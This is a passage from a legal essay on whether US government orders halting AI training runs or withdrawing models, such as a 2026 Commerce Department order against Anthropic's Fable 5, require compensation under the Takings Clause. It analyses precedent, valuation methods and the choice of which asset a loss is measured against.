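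Justice John Marshall Harlan, grandson of the justice who wrote *Mugler*, dissented. He pointed out that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms closed a lawful, productive industry at severe cost. The mines had no realistic use except mining gold, so their owners had lost all beneficial use while the order lasted. All the government wanted from the mines was their "complete immobilization" and the release of the miners, and it got both. Harlan thought it made no sense for payment to depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the property. He also distinguished wartime price and rent controls, which applied across the nation, from an order aimed at a small group of companies.

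Justice Felix Frankfurter also dissented, on a narrower ground. He thought the statute extending the deadline might itself entitle the owners to payment, and he wanted the lower court to settle that before any court considered the constitutional question.

Harlan was right that the owners would have been no worse off if soldiers had occupied the mines. But the Supreme Court has kept Burton's distinction between seizing property and forbidding its use, most clearly in *Horne*, the raisin case. A developer relying on Harlan's dissent would be asking a court to reject that distinction.

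### Seizure, demolition and fire

Harlan's remark about the flag referred to *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). In 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It required mine officials to act as its agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!" The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the owners' managers kept running the mines. The government had to pay Pewee $2,241.26 for the loss that government control had caused.

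*Pewee* would cover the nationalization of an AI developer. If officials took control of the developer's data centers and directed its staff, the government would be operating the business and would have to pay, even if its purpose was to stop a dangerous training run. It would probably owe nothing under *Central Eureka* for telling the same staff to stop work for a few weeks.

In *Caltex*, the Army paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed but refused to pay for the Philippine oil terminals it had demolished. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, comparing the demolition to destroying a building in the path of a fire. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the public should bear the loss when the government takes a person's property for the war effort.

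*Bowditch* arose from the great Boston fire of November 1872. Under the common law, anyone could destroy property when truly necessary to stop a fire, and the owner had no remedy. But a Massachusetts statute offered compensation if certain fire officials had jointly ordered the demolition. The claimant got nothing because he could not prove such an order. *Bowditch* therefore partly concerns a legislature's choice to pay for some emergency losses, which the Constitution had not been held to require.

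In both cases the danger was already close. An order to delete a checkpoint would resemble them if thieves were copying it at the time, but not if officials only feared what the finished model might do next year.

### Whether *Central Eureka* reaches peacetime

Part of Burton's reasoning does not depend on a formal state of war. He said that courts decide each case on its facts and that losing the most profitable use of property does not by itself entitle the owner to payment. In *Penn Central*, a peacetime case about a railroad station, Justice Brennan cited Burton's opinion alongside the cases about the cedars and the brickyard. Courts have also been reluctant to require payment for peacetime security measures. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit rejected claims by American engineers who had lost well-paid jobs in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions.

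Pandemic closure orders are closer parallels to L-208, because they also shut down lawful businesses. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the Fifth Circuit found no taking where a Mississippi city had closed a salon for about seven weeks. The court relied on ordinary takings rules rather than on wartime conditions.

The rest of Burton's reasoning fits peacetime poorly. He compared the owners' losses with the lives and freedom that other people were giving up, and that comparison means little when the public is not making such sacrifices. If officials could invoke the same exemption by describing competition with China over AI as a struggle for national survival, it might last for decades and leave the industry with very little protection under the Takings Clause.

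Burton also stressed that the restriction was temporary. Gold ore does not spoil, and the owners could mine it after 1945, although some probably found reopening expensive. A frontier model kept off the market for 33 months would be obsolete. When a court decides whether a restriction on software is temporary, it should consider the product's commercial life as well as the length of the restriction.

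The mine owners lost in *Central Eureka* even though gold mining threatened nobody, so a government halting a dangerous training run would in one respect have a better case than the War Production Board had. If a wartime government can close a harmless industry without paying compensation, a peacetime government can reasonably argue that it need not pay for briefly stopping an activity that officials have good evidence is dangerous. *Central Eureka* therefore strongly supports a short, industry-wide halt, but it supports a long ban on one company's model much more weakly.

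#### Secret evidence

If the government says it cannot reveal why it issued a security order, a court may be unable to decide whether the danger was real, a problem the mine owners did not face. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging an apparently valid defense to a contract claim, the court should leave the parties where they were. Courts might not extend that rule to constitutional claims, but if they did, a developer that had already lost its revenue would bear the loss.

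### What authority the government has over a model

The government based the Fable 5 order on export law. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the Commerce letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation on exports that might help foreign military-intelligence services, authorizes "is-informed" letters.

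Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its California office has legally exported it to the engineer's own country. Lawfare calls the order's legal framework at least "facially plausible," and explains that such a letter takes effect without the notice and public comment a new regulation usually needs.

The weak point is whether a user who types a prompt receives any technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information in their answers. It adds that Commerce has said potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights was abandoned. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over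 AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere use.

Export law would fit a halt order even less well, because a company that trains a model in its own American data center exports nothing. Commerce could still slow a run by barring foreign employees from working on it, as the June letter barred them from using the two finished models. For models with published weights, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulation. A federal halt order would therefore probably be challenged as unlawful before any court considered payment.

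### Injunctions, payment and the Tucker Act

Nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented. Congress consented to takings claims in the Tucker Act of 1887, under which large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides them without a jury. The court can award money, but in a takings case it cannot order the Commerce Department to withdraw a letter, so a developer that wants its model back online has to sue in federal district court.

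An injunction is the normal remedy for an unlawful order, because the Takings Clause requires compensation for takings the government is authorized to make, and an official without authority should stop. Burton noted in *Central Eureka* that an injunction is ordinarily the remedy for arbitrary government action, citing the 1952 decision that ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Compensating owners for unlawful orders could also let officials who exceed the powers Congress granted commit the Treasury to purchases Congress never approved.

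An injunction does not compensate an AI developer for revenue already lost, and the government's order can end before a judge rules, as happened in the suit by Anthropic's customer Legion. Congress also exempted actions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

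A developer also cannot easily seek an injunction and compensation at the same time, because another statute generally bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the same owner has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. A developer that sues for an injunction first still has to file its compensation claim within six years. It also has to change its position, arguing in one court that the order was unauthorized and in the other that the order was authorized and therefore requires payment.

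### *Darby* and the order that turns out to be illegal

The Federal Circuit made that change of position much easier in a case about the pandemic. A moratorium on evictions from Congress, which covered only some properties, expired in July 2020. That September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered landlords across the country not to evict certain tenants who could not pay rent. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the order because the CDC had probably exceeded its statutory power.

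A group of landlords then sued for compensation. The government argued that an unauthorized order could not be a taking, and the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit revived it by two votes to one. The majority held that an unlawful order can still count as authorized for takings purposes if officials issued it in good faith within the general scope of their duties and Congress had not clearly forbidden it.

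According to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium*, the court also accepted that the landlords had alleged a physical taking, because the eviction ban forced them to let people stay after their right to do so had ended. This part of the decision would do little to help Anthropic, because the June order did not give anyone possession of its weights.

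Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, and other judges also dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case on June 6, 2025. The dissenters read the Supreme Court's precedents as holding that unauthorized acts cannot make the government liable for a taking. In the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), the government asked for until November 3 to petition the Supreme Court, but it did not file a petition. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for the landlords' trade association, reported that the case would move on to financial recovery and that other owners could still join.

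The dissenters have a point about Congress's control of spending, but the majority's rule is fairer to owners, who lose as much from an illegal order as from a legal one. Under the dissenters' rule, the government could avoid paying by proving that its own officials had broken the law.

The bump-stock owners have benefited from *Darby*. A developer could too, because controlling exports is plainly part of the Commerce Secretary's job. If evidence showed that officials used export law as a pretext to punish Anthropic, they would not have acted in good faith, and its better remedy would be an injunction.

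## What the model or run was worth before and after the order

A developer that owned its model, had a right to sell it and could reasonably expect to go on selling it still has to prove what the order cost. A court usually looks at the fraction of value the owner lost when it decides whether there was a taking, and if it finds one, it needs a dollar amount to award.

Suppose a withdrawal order costs a company $2 billion on a model worth $20 billion. The loss is only 10 percent of the model's value, so a court would probably find no taking and award nothing. If officials instead seized the only copy of a model worth $5 million, the court would not need to calculate the fraction lost, because a seizure is a taking however small the loss, and the developer would collect $5 million.

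### Fair market value

For both purposes, courts start from fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when both know the relevant facts and neither has to make a deal. Because the owner did not agree to sell, the court has to estimate what a voluntary sale would have brought, which Justice Felix Frankfurter called "a guess, as well informed as possible" in the Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949).

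The imagined buyer pays nothing for an owner's sentimental attachment. The government's gain doesn't count either, because, as Holmes wrote in 1910, the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained." If officials withdrew a model partly so that only their own cyberdefense teams could use it, its value to those teams would not raise the award.

Courts set the value as of the date of the taking, which for Claude Fable 5 would be June 12, 2026. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the government generally doesn't owe compensation for a fall in value while it is still deciding what to do. The date matters more for a model than for land because a model can lose a noticeable share of its value in a month.

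#### Three ways to estimate it

The best evidence of value is the recent sale price of similar property. A court valuing a farm can look at sales of neighboring farms, but frontier developers rarely sell their best models. Although investors buy shares in the developers, share prices also reflect staff, brand, computing contracts and future models.

An appraiser can instead forecast the model's income and convert it into a present value. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, so the appraiser reduces each year's income by a discount rate, which is higher for riskier investments. Suppose a model will earn $4 billion after costs in its first year, $2 billion in its second and $1 billion in its third. The model is worth about $6.0 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent, and about $4.2 billion at 40 percent. The income forecast is even less certain than the rate. FutureSearch's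 *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gave a range of $58 billion to $149 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue only 11 months ahead. One model's income is harder to predict than the revenue of a whole company with an established business, because it depends on what rivals release.

The third method values a model at what it would cost to build an equivalent one. Its main weakness is that a failed training run can cost as much as a successful one. The cost of a single model is also hard to determine. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a list of the research group's publications, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that money also paid for serving customers and for research on other models.

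For a withdrawn model with customers, discounted income is probably the best of the three. Replacement cost is more useful for a checkpoint, since a buyer would not pay much more than the cost of training its own, apart from a premium for the time saved.

### What the payment leaves out

Courts exclude consequential losses from compensation because these losses follow from a taking but are not part of the property taken. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land on which a family business depended. Justice Brandeis wrote that the destruction of the business was "an unintended incident of the taking of land," and the owners received no compensation for the business.

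Such losses can also reach a developer's customers. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, told the court that the order had done "existential" harm to its business, The Next Web reported. MLex quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. An award to Anthropic would not cover Legion's losses. If Legion sued for its own compensation, *Omnia*, the steel-contract case, would weigh against its claim because the government did not take over its contract.

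Lost profits alone are not enough either. In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit gives the example of a developer that owned 62 acres and could not get a permit to build on 9.4 acres of wetland. Its claim failed because it proved that it had lost significant profits but not how much the market value of the 62 acres had fallen. An AI developer can use profit forecasts to show what a buyer would have paid for the model, but it can't add up the sales it missed and claim the total as compensation.

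Income from unlawful uses doesn't count toward value, even if customers would have paid for them. If nuisance law already forbade selling a model without biological-weapons filters, the court would value the model with the filters on. Foreign sales of Fable 5 are different, because no license requirement specific to the model existed until the June letter. A court that excluded those sales as unlawful would be relying on the order itself to find that the order caused no loss.

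### Temporary takings

#### The Omaha laundry

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees and one of the three brothers who ran the company. Kimball had no other way to serve its regular customers, so it suspended business. The Army returned the plant in March 1946. A jury awarded the company $252,000 in rent, at $70,000 a year, and another $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear.

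Kimball wanted the difference between the plant's market value when the Army took it and its value when the Army gave it back. The Supreme Court refused, because everyone had known the taking was temporary, and held that the right measure was the rent the plant could have earned. Frankfurter pointed out that Kimball's method could leave an owner with nothing if the property's price did not fall. According to OpenJurist, a case-law website, 15 later decisions quote that passage.

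Kimball also asked for the value of its "trade routes," meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers. The Court held, 5–4, that Kimball could be paid for them. An owner who loses a building permanently can usually move the business elsewhere, but Kimball could not sensibly build a second laundry when it might get the first one back at any time. The government had therefore taken the use of the customer relationships, even though the Army did not want them. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had never used the trade routes and that the majority had invented a new constitutional doctrine to make the government pay for them.

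The Court sent the case back and asked for "solid evidence." A court can assume that land and buildings are worth something, but the owner of an intangible asset has to prove that a buyer would pay anything for it. One way is to show that the business earns more than its physical property would normally earn. Kimball's average profit was about $39,000 a year. Kimball valued its property at $650,000, so this was an ordinary return of 6 percent, which suggested that the trade routes added nothing. The government's experts had valued the same property at about $450,000, which made the return about 9 percent, high enough that the trade routes could have been valuable. A government that argues for a low value for an AI company's chips could make the same mistake, because a lower value would leave more of the company's income to attribute to the model.

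#### The flooded campground

*First English* applied the same approach to regulation. In February 1978, a flood destroyed the buildings at a church's campground in a canyon near Los Angeles. The next January, the county banned construction there while it studied the danger. The church sued for compensation, claiming it had lost all use of the land. California's courts would not let it collect money for the period before a court struck down the ban.

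The Supreme Court reversed and set the payment for a temporary taking at the value of the use lost while the ban was in force. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the church had lost all use of its land, and it left open whether the county could defend the ban as a safety measure. It also did not address ordinary delays, such as waiting for a building permit. On remand, a California appeals court found no taking, so the church received no compensation for the campground despite winning in the Supreme Court.

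The two cases suggest that the measure for an AI model under a temporary order is its rental value, meaning what another company would have paid to run the model and keep the income for those weeks. Under *Kimball*, the claim could also include the loss of customers who left for a rival and never came back. But unlike the laundry, which had nothing else to offer, Anthropic kept serving its customers with other models.

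### The but-for value

Courts want an asset's but-for value, which is what it would have been worth without the order. This can be lower than its value before the order, because the asset may have been about to lose value anyway.

The Treasury lent Chrysler money during the financial crisis, and the company filed for bankruptcy on April 30, 2009. Two weeks later, it moved to cancel 789 dealers' franchise agreements. Some of the dealers sued, arguing that the government had forced Chrysler to drop them. In *A & D Auto Sales*, which also involved General Motors dealers, the Federal Circuit held that the dealers had to show what their franchises would have been worth without the government's action.

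After a full trial, the Chrysler dealers could not show that their franchises would have had value without the government's rescue. They conceded that Chrysler would have gone into liquidation without federal money, and the trial judge found that a liquidating Chrysler would have canceled every franchise. The Federal Circuit affirmed in *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (2020). The dealers' experts had assumed that the dealerships would survive, and had included the value of other assets in their valuation of the franchise agreements, the only property at issue. An expert who values a withdrawn model by counting everything customers pay an AI company would risk the same criticism, since some of that money pays for chips and support staff.

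The dealers asked the Supreme Court to review the rule. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Mike Finnin Motors, Inc. v. United States*, they argued that it conflicts with *Horne*, the raisin case, in which the Court refused to use a hypothetical market to reduce what the government owed. That objection is fair when the government seizes something with an obvious market price, but less convincing when it restricts use, because the restriction's cost is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

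For a training run, three things should lower the but-for value:

- Some runs fail. A model may turn out no better than the one it was meant to replace, and a buyer would pay less for an unfinished run because of that risk.
- The developer might have stopped anyway. If a halt order lasts three months and the company had already planned a six-week pause for safety work, the order caused only the rest of the delay.
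- The market may have expected regulation. If a statute already required a safety review before release, a buyer would have allowed for the time and the chance of failing it.

### A worked halt order

Suppose a company is partway through a training run. It has a 70 percent chance of ending up with a model worth $10 billion and a 30 percent chance of ending up with nothing useful. It still has to spend $1.8 billion to finish, whether or not the run succeeds. Before the order, an informed buyer who was willing to bear the risk would have paid:

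(70% × $10 billion) − $1.8 billion = $5.2 billion

Then the government orders a permanent halt. The company keeps its latest checkpoint, which it can turn into a smaller product worth $1.3 billion. It has lost $3.9 billion, or 75 percent of the $5.2 billion the run was worth before the order.

If an order halts a run that was expected to produce a $10 billion model, the company's legal loss is much less than $10 billion, because it did not yet have the model and no longer has to pay to finish it. Money already spent does not count, because a buyer would pay the same for what the run could still produce whether the company had spent $1 billion or $4 billion.

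The result depends heavily on the chance of success. If it was 50 percent, the run was worth $3.2 billion and the loss is $1.9 billion, or 59 percent. If it was 90 percent, the loss is $5.9 billion, or 82 percent. The two sides' experts could therefore disagree by $4 billion over the odds alone. The best evidence would be the company's internal forecasts from before the order, because the company made them to decide whether to keep spending rather than to win a lawsuit.

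The calculation also assumes that stopping saves the full $1.8 billion. A company that has promised to pay a cloud provider for chips may owe much of that money anyway. The government would call this debt a consequential loss. The company could reply that a buyer of the run would have taken over the same contract, so the debt belongs in the before-and-after comparison.

#### When expected orders lower the baseline

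Suppose buyers had expected a 20 percent chance that the government would block the finished model without paying. The chance of having a model to sell would fall to 56 percent, and the run would have been worth $3.8 billion before the order. If the checkpoint is still worth $1.3 billion, the loss would be $2.5 billion, or 66 percent. If buyers had put the risk at 50 percent, the run would have been worth only $1.7 billion, and the loss would be $400 million, or 24 percent.

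The order has the same effect on the company in each case, but the measured loss shrinks as uncompensated orders become more likely. Justice Kennedy warned about this circularity in *Lucas*, and here it affects the price as well as the owner's expectations. Buyers who expected full compensation would have little reason to pay less, even if they thought an order was likely, so a court that uses the price to decide whether the government owes compensation assumes part of the answer.

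The government has a reasonable argument for using the lower baseline anyway. An investor who bought shares cheaply because of the risk of an order would get a windfall if the government paid as though the risk had never existed. The argument is strongest for people who invested after a public warning, such as buyers in the November share sale, who had the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. It is much less clear for earlier investors. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked four days after the shutdown whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product.

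An older rule from *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power* (1961) offers a partial solution. The Supreme Court told judges to ignore any fall in value caused by the coming taking once the government was committed to the project. A court applying this rule to AI would account for rules that already bound the developer but ignore any loss in value caused by fear of the order in dispute. That would stop officials from threatening a company for months and then paying the lower price that resulted. It would not settle how to treat a general expectation that Washington will regulate AI somehow, which the government could fairly call an ordinary risk of the business.

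### Obsolescence

A house under a building ban is usually still worth something when the ban ends, but by the time an order against a model ends, cheaper models may be just as good. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If prices fall at the same rate, what a developer could sell for $100 today will sell for about $7.70 in a year.

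At that rate, the capability keeps 1/13ᵗ of its price after *t* years. It loses 72 percent of its price in six months and about an eighth in 19 days, the time Fable 5 was offline.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year across all the milestones it examined.

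| Fall in price per year | Lost in 19 days | Lost in six months | Days until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8.0% | 55% | 157 |
| 10-fold | 11.3% | 68% | 110 |
| 13-fold | 12.5% | 72% | 99 |
| 40-fold | 17.5% | 84% | 69 |

These percentages also give a rough measure of the loss from a temporary withdrawal. If a model sells the same amount each day while its price falls 13-fold a year, an order withdrawing it for the next 19 days would cost the developer about an eighth of the model's remaining lifetime revenue. That is less than the 18 percent loss that the Federal Circuit found too small in *CCA Associates v US* (2011). An order would have to last about 99 days to take half of the remaining revenue. This assumes that the court compares the loss with the value of that one model, which the government would dispute.

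Delay can be even more damaging to an unfinished run. If the government in the earlier example had halted the run for six months, the finished model would be worth about $2.8 billion instead of $10 billion. With a 70 percent chance of success and $1.8 billion left to spend, the run would be worth only about $140 million. The company would do better to abandon the run and sell the checkpoint, so a six-month halt could cost almost as much as a permanent one.

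This probably overstates the loss. Epoch's figure measures cost, and a developer with loyal customers may not have to cut its prices as quickly as costs fall. People also use more AI as it gets cheaper, so revenue can hold up while the price of each answer drops. Most importantly, prices fall partly because rivals keep improving. If a halt bound every frontier developer, that improvement would slow, and each company's unfinished model would keep more of its value. A six-month halt that could ruin a company if it alone had to stop could therefore be tolerable if its competitors had to stop too.

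A developer should not collect twice for a model's obsolescence. Under *Kimball* it could claim the model's rental value while the order was in force, and the rent for a new model is high because its early months are the most profitable. If the court also awarded the drop in the model's price over the same period, the developer would be compensated twice for the same lost income.

### Estimating the loss from the Fable 5 order

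#### The market's reaction

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, so the order's effect can't be measured from a stock price. The nearest substitute was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that let traders bet on the company's value before it was listed. Malwa, in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, reported that the contract fell 3.7 percent to about $1,627. It had traded above $1,800 after Fable 5 came out, but the decline from that price began before the order, so the order can't explain all of it.

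A 3.7 percent fall in the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest funding round is about $36 billion. That figure deserves little weight because only $8.6 million of these contracts were outstanding, and a few traders could therefore have moved the price.

Anthropic's revenue also suggests that $36 billion is far too high as a measure of what the order took. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the quarter before, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Even if the order had stopped all of the company's sales for 19 days, Anthropic would have lost about $2.4 billion in revenue. The traders' reaction implies a loss about 15 times as large, though the order affected only two models. Most of the fall must have reflected other fears, such as a longer shutdown, a delayed share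 sale or more orders later. Those fears were reasonable, but a possible future order has not taken anything yet.

#### The forecasts

FutureSearch compared its forecasts from before the order with new ones on June 18, while the models were offline, and again after the government lifted the controls.

| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
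| Same, low end of range | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |
| Listing date, median | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Listing date, late end of range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

The median value rose while the models were offline, and the government would point to that increase. But FutureSearch attributed it to SpaceX's successful listing, which raised expectations for other very large technology companies. A proper but-for comparison would remove the influence of the listing, and the order's effect might then look worse.

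Anthropic would point to the low end, which fell by $123 billion and later recovered most of that. A worse low end matters even if the median stays the same, because buyers pay less for a riskier asset. But the low end describes an unlikely outcome, so the company can't claim the whole $123 billion as a loss. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the June median, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. That success makes a lasting loss harder to prove, though the company may still have lost value in June.

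FutureSearch left its forecast of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, ran on models the order did not cover. Some Fable users probably switched to those models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), twice the price of Opus 4.8. A customer who switched to Opus and used it as much would have paid Anthropic half as much, so the court should subtract that revenue from the loss.

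Growth slowed in the third quarter, but that is weak evidence that the order did harm, because the order was in force almost entirely in the second quarter. Mowshowitz suggests several other causes, including disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of the rule that Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers."

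#### Sales to Americans

The order's terms covered only exports and foreign users, so the government would argue that Anthropic caused its own American losses by switching the models off for everyone.

Americans would have kept their access without the letter, so the order was a cause of their losses in the ordinary sense, but takings law requires a closer connection. In *Ridge Line v. United States* (2003), a flooding case, the Federal Circuit asked whether the damage was the direct, natural or probable result of the government's action. An official who bars all foreign users from a service that can't check nationality should expect the company to turn it off. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* called the takedown voluntary only "in a manner of speaking," because Anthropic faced penalties for not complying.

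The government could reply by citing the Chrysler litigation, where the trial judge found that federal officials had not coerced the company into dropping its dealers. But Chrysler had asked for a loan and accepted its conditions, whereas Anthropic received a legal command. Anthropic's claim for American sales during those 19 days is therefore fairly strong.

If Americans bought half of Fable's output and a court counted only foreign sales, the estimated loss would fall from about an eighth of the model's revenue to about a sixteenth.

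## Which asset the loss is compared with

Both figures assume that a court would compare the loss with the value of one model. The government would propose a larger asset, such as Anthropic's whole range of models or the company itself, because the percentage lost falls as the asset grows. Lawyers call the asset in this comparison the denominator. A Federalist Society article gives the example of a rule against using one particular acre. Someone who owns only that acre loses everything, but someone who also owns nine others loses 10 percent.

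### Brandeis's whole-property argument

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahon* decision, Holmes looked only at the coal that had to stay in the ground. Brandeis objected in his dissent that "values are relative" and that courts should compare the value of that coal with the value of the whole property.

Brandeis also argued that owners can't increase their rights against the public by dividing their property. Suppose a city limits the height of buildings, and a landowner sells everything more than 100 feet above the ground. The buyer owns only space where the city forbids building. Brandeis assumed nobody would let this sale defeat the height limit, and he asked why a sale of underground rights should have more effect.

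This is a good answer to an owner who splits property to win a lawsuit. It is less convincing against Pennsylvania Coal, which had sold the surface for ordinary business reasons 43 years before the Kohler Act. If the "whole property" included the Mahons' lot, Brandeis was also reducing the company's percentage loss by counting land it no longer owned.

The Supreme Court moved toward Brandeis's view in *Penn Central*. The railroad argued that New York had taken all of its air rights above Grand Central Terminal. Justice Brennan answered that takings law "does not divide a single parcel into discrete segments" and looks at "the parcel as a whole." In that case, the parcel was the city tax block containing the station. The Center for Progressive Reform says this endorsed Brandeis's analysis over Holmes's. Measured the same way in *Keystone*, the coal companies' loss was less than 2 percent of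 the whole.

*Penn Central* prevents an owner from comparing the loss with too small an asset, but it doesn't clearly prevent the government from using one that is too large. New York's highest court had taken account of the railroad's other properties near the station. In a footnote in *Lucas*, Justice Scalia called that approach "extreme" and "unsupportable." He didn't have to decide the question there, but the footnote is a developer's best authority against comparing its loss with the value of the whole company.

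### *Murr* and the two river lots

In the early 1960s a Wisconsin couple, the Murrs, bought two neighboring lots on the St. Croix River. They built a cabin on Lot F and transferred that lot to the family's plumbing company, but kept the empty Lot E in their own names. From 1976, state rules required a building lot to have at least an acre of usable land, and neither lot had that much. An exception protected small lots that already had separate owners. But if one owner held two small neighboring lots, the rules merged them, and the owner could not sell or develop them separately.

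The couple's four children received Lot F in 1994 and Lot E in 1995. About ten years later they wanted to sell Lot E to pay for moving the cabin, and the county refused permission.

According to the government's appraisal, the lots were worth $771,000 as two building sites and $698,300 as one merged property, a loss of 9.4 percent. The same appraisal put Lot F alone at $373,000, which implies about $398,000 for Lot E as a building site. The family's appraiser thought Lot E would be worth only $40,000 if nobody could build on it. The loss was therefore about 90 percent of the value of Lot E alone.

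The family lost, 5–3, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murr et al. v. Wisconsin et al* (2017). Wisconsin wanted state law, including the merger rule the family was challenging, to define the asset. Justice Kennedy objected that a state could then defeat claims by legally combining an owner's scattered land. The family wanted the boundary between the lots to define the asset. Kennedy also objected to this, because owners in some places can easily move such boundaries and might do so when they expect a regulation.

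He held that the answer depends on whether an owner should reasonably expect the law to treat the holdings as one parcel or several. Courts should consider:

- how state and local law divides the property, which deserves "substantial weight";
- the property's physical characteristics, including whether it lies in an area where regulation is likely;
- the property's value under the regulation, and especially whether the restricted part makes the owner's other property more valuable.

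Kennedy thought all three factors favored treating the lots as one parcel. State law had merged them, they adjoined along their longest edge and lay on a river that governments had long regulated, and they were worth far more together than the $413,000 they would have fetched as separate restricted lots. *From a Muddle to a Mudslide*, a Cato Institute article, says that treating the lots as one "sealed the Murrs' fate" because the merged property had lost so little value.

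#### Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice Roberts was not troubled by the result, but he thought state property lines should define the asset in all but exceptional cases. He would have let a court consider the owner's neighboring land later, when it decided whether the regulation was a taking.

Roberts gave the example of a person who buys two lots from different sellers. Lot A is inland, and Lot B borders a beach where a protected turtle turns out to nest. The state then bans all development and recreation on Lot B. The owner should have a strong claim for a total loss, but under Kennedy's test the state can argue that the two lots are one parcel and that much of its value remains. He called this "double counting" because the reasonableness of the regulation counts in the government's favor twice, first when the court defines the asset and again when it decides whether the burden was too great.

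Roberts was right about the likelihood of regulation, which courts already consider under investment-backed expectations. But his rule depends on clear boundaries, like the lot lines on a county map, and it would be difficult to apply to AI because no public register shows where one model ends and the next begins.

### Five possible assets for an AI developer

A court adapting *Murr* to an AI developer could compare the loss with the value of the training run, the finished model, a family of related models, the AI business or the whole company.

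Ordinary property law gives some support to treating each model as a separate asset, because the weights are a distinct file that the developer can keep secret, license or sell on its own. But according to Musser, trade-secret law can also protect the improvements behind a model individually, as well as collectively in the weights. A developer could therefore claim that an order had completely destroyed one training technique. If the technique has little use outside the model, though, it should be counted as part of the model, for the same reason that the Murrs' lots were counted as one parcel.

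Commercial practice also supports a model-by-model comparison. In an August 2025 interview on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Amodei described a model that costs $100 million to train one year and brings in $200 million the next. In that second year, the developer also spends $1 billion on the next model, so the company reports an $800 million loss. But "if every model was a company," he said, the first model would be profitable. He compared the industry to drug development, where a firm can track the costs and revenue of each product.

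The government could answer that Amodei called his example cartoonish and was explaining profits, not ownership, and that models often work together. Fable 5 sent risky requests to Opus 4.8, and customers could move between Anthropic's models. If a developer sells access to several models through one subscription and builds them with the same code and data, it may be more natural to compare the loss with the value of the whole family of models. The government's argument would be weaker for a model that has its own price and customers who use nothing else.

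The Federal Circuit's decision in *Lost Tree Village v. United States* (2013) helps the AI developer. A company had built a large gated community in Florida and later wanted to fill a small wetland plot nearby. The court compared the loss with that plot alone, because the company had not treated it as part of the same development. An AI developer with a separate budget and business plan for each model could make a similar argument, although the case was decided before *Murr*.

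The whole company is the hardest choice to justify. For Anthropic it is nearly the same as the AI business, but for Google's parent, Alphabet, it would include search advertising and YouTube. Kennedy wrote that a court has less reason to combine holdings that lack a "special relationship," such as small lots in different parts of a city. Having the same shareholders does not make YouTube part of an AI model. A company's value also changes for unrelated reasons. FutureSearch attributed the delay it expected in Anthropic's share sale mainly to extra disclosure and review, rather than to customer demand for the models.

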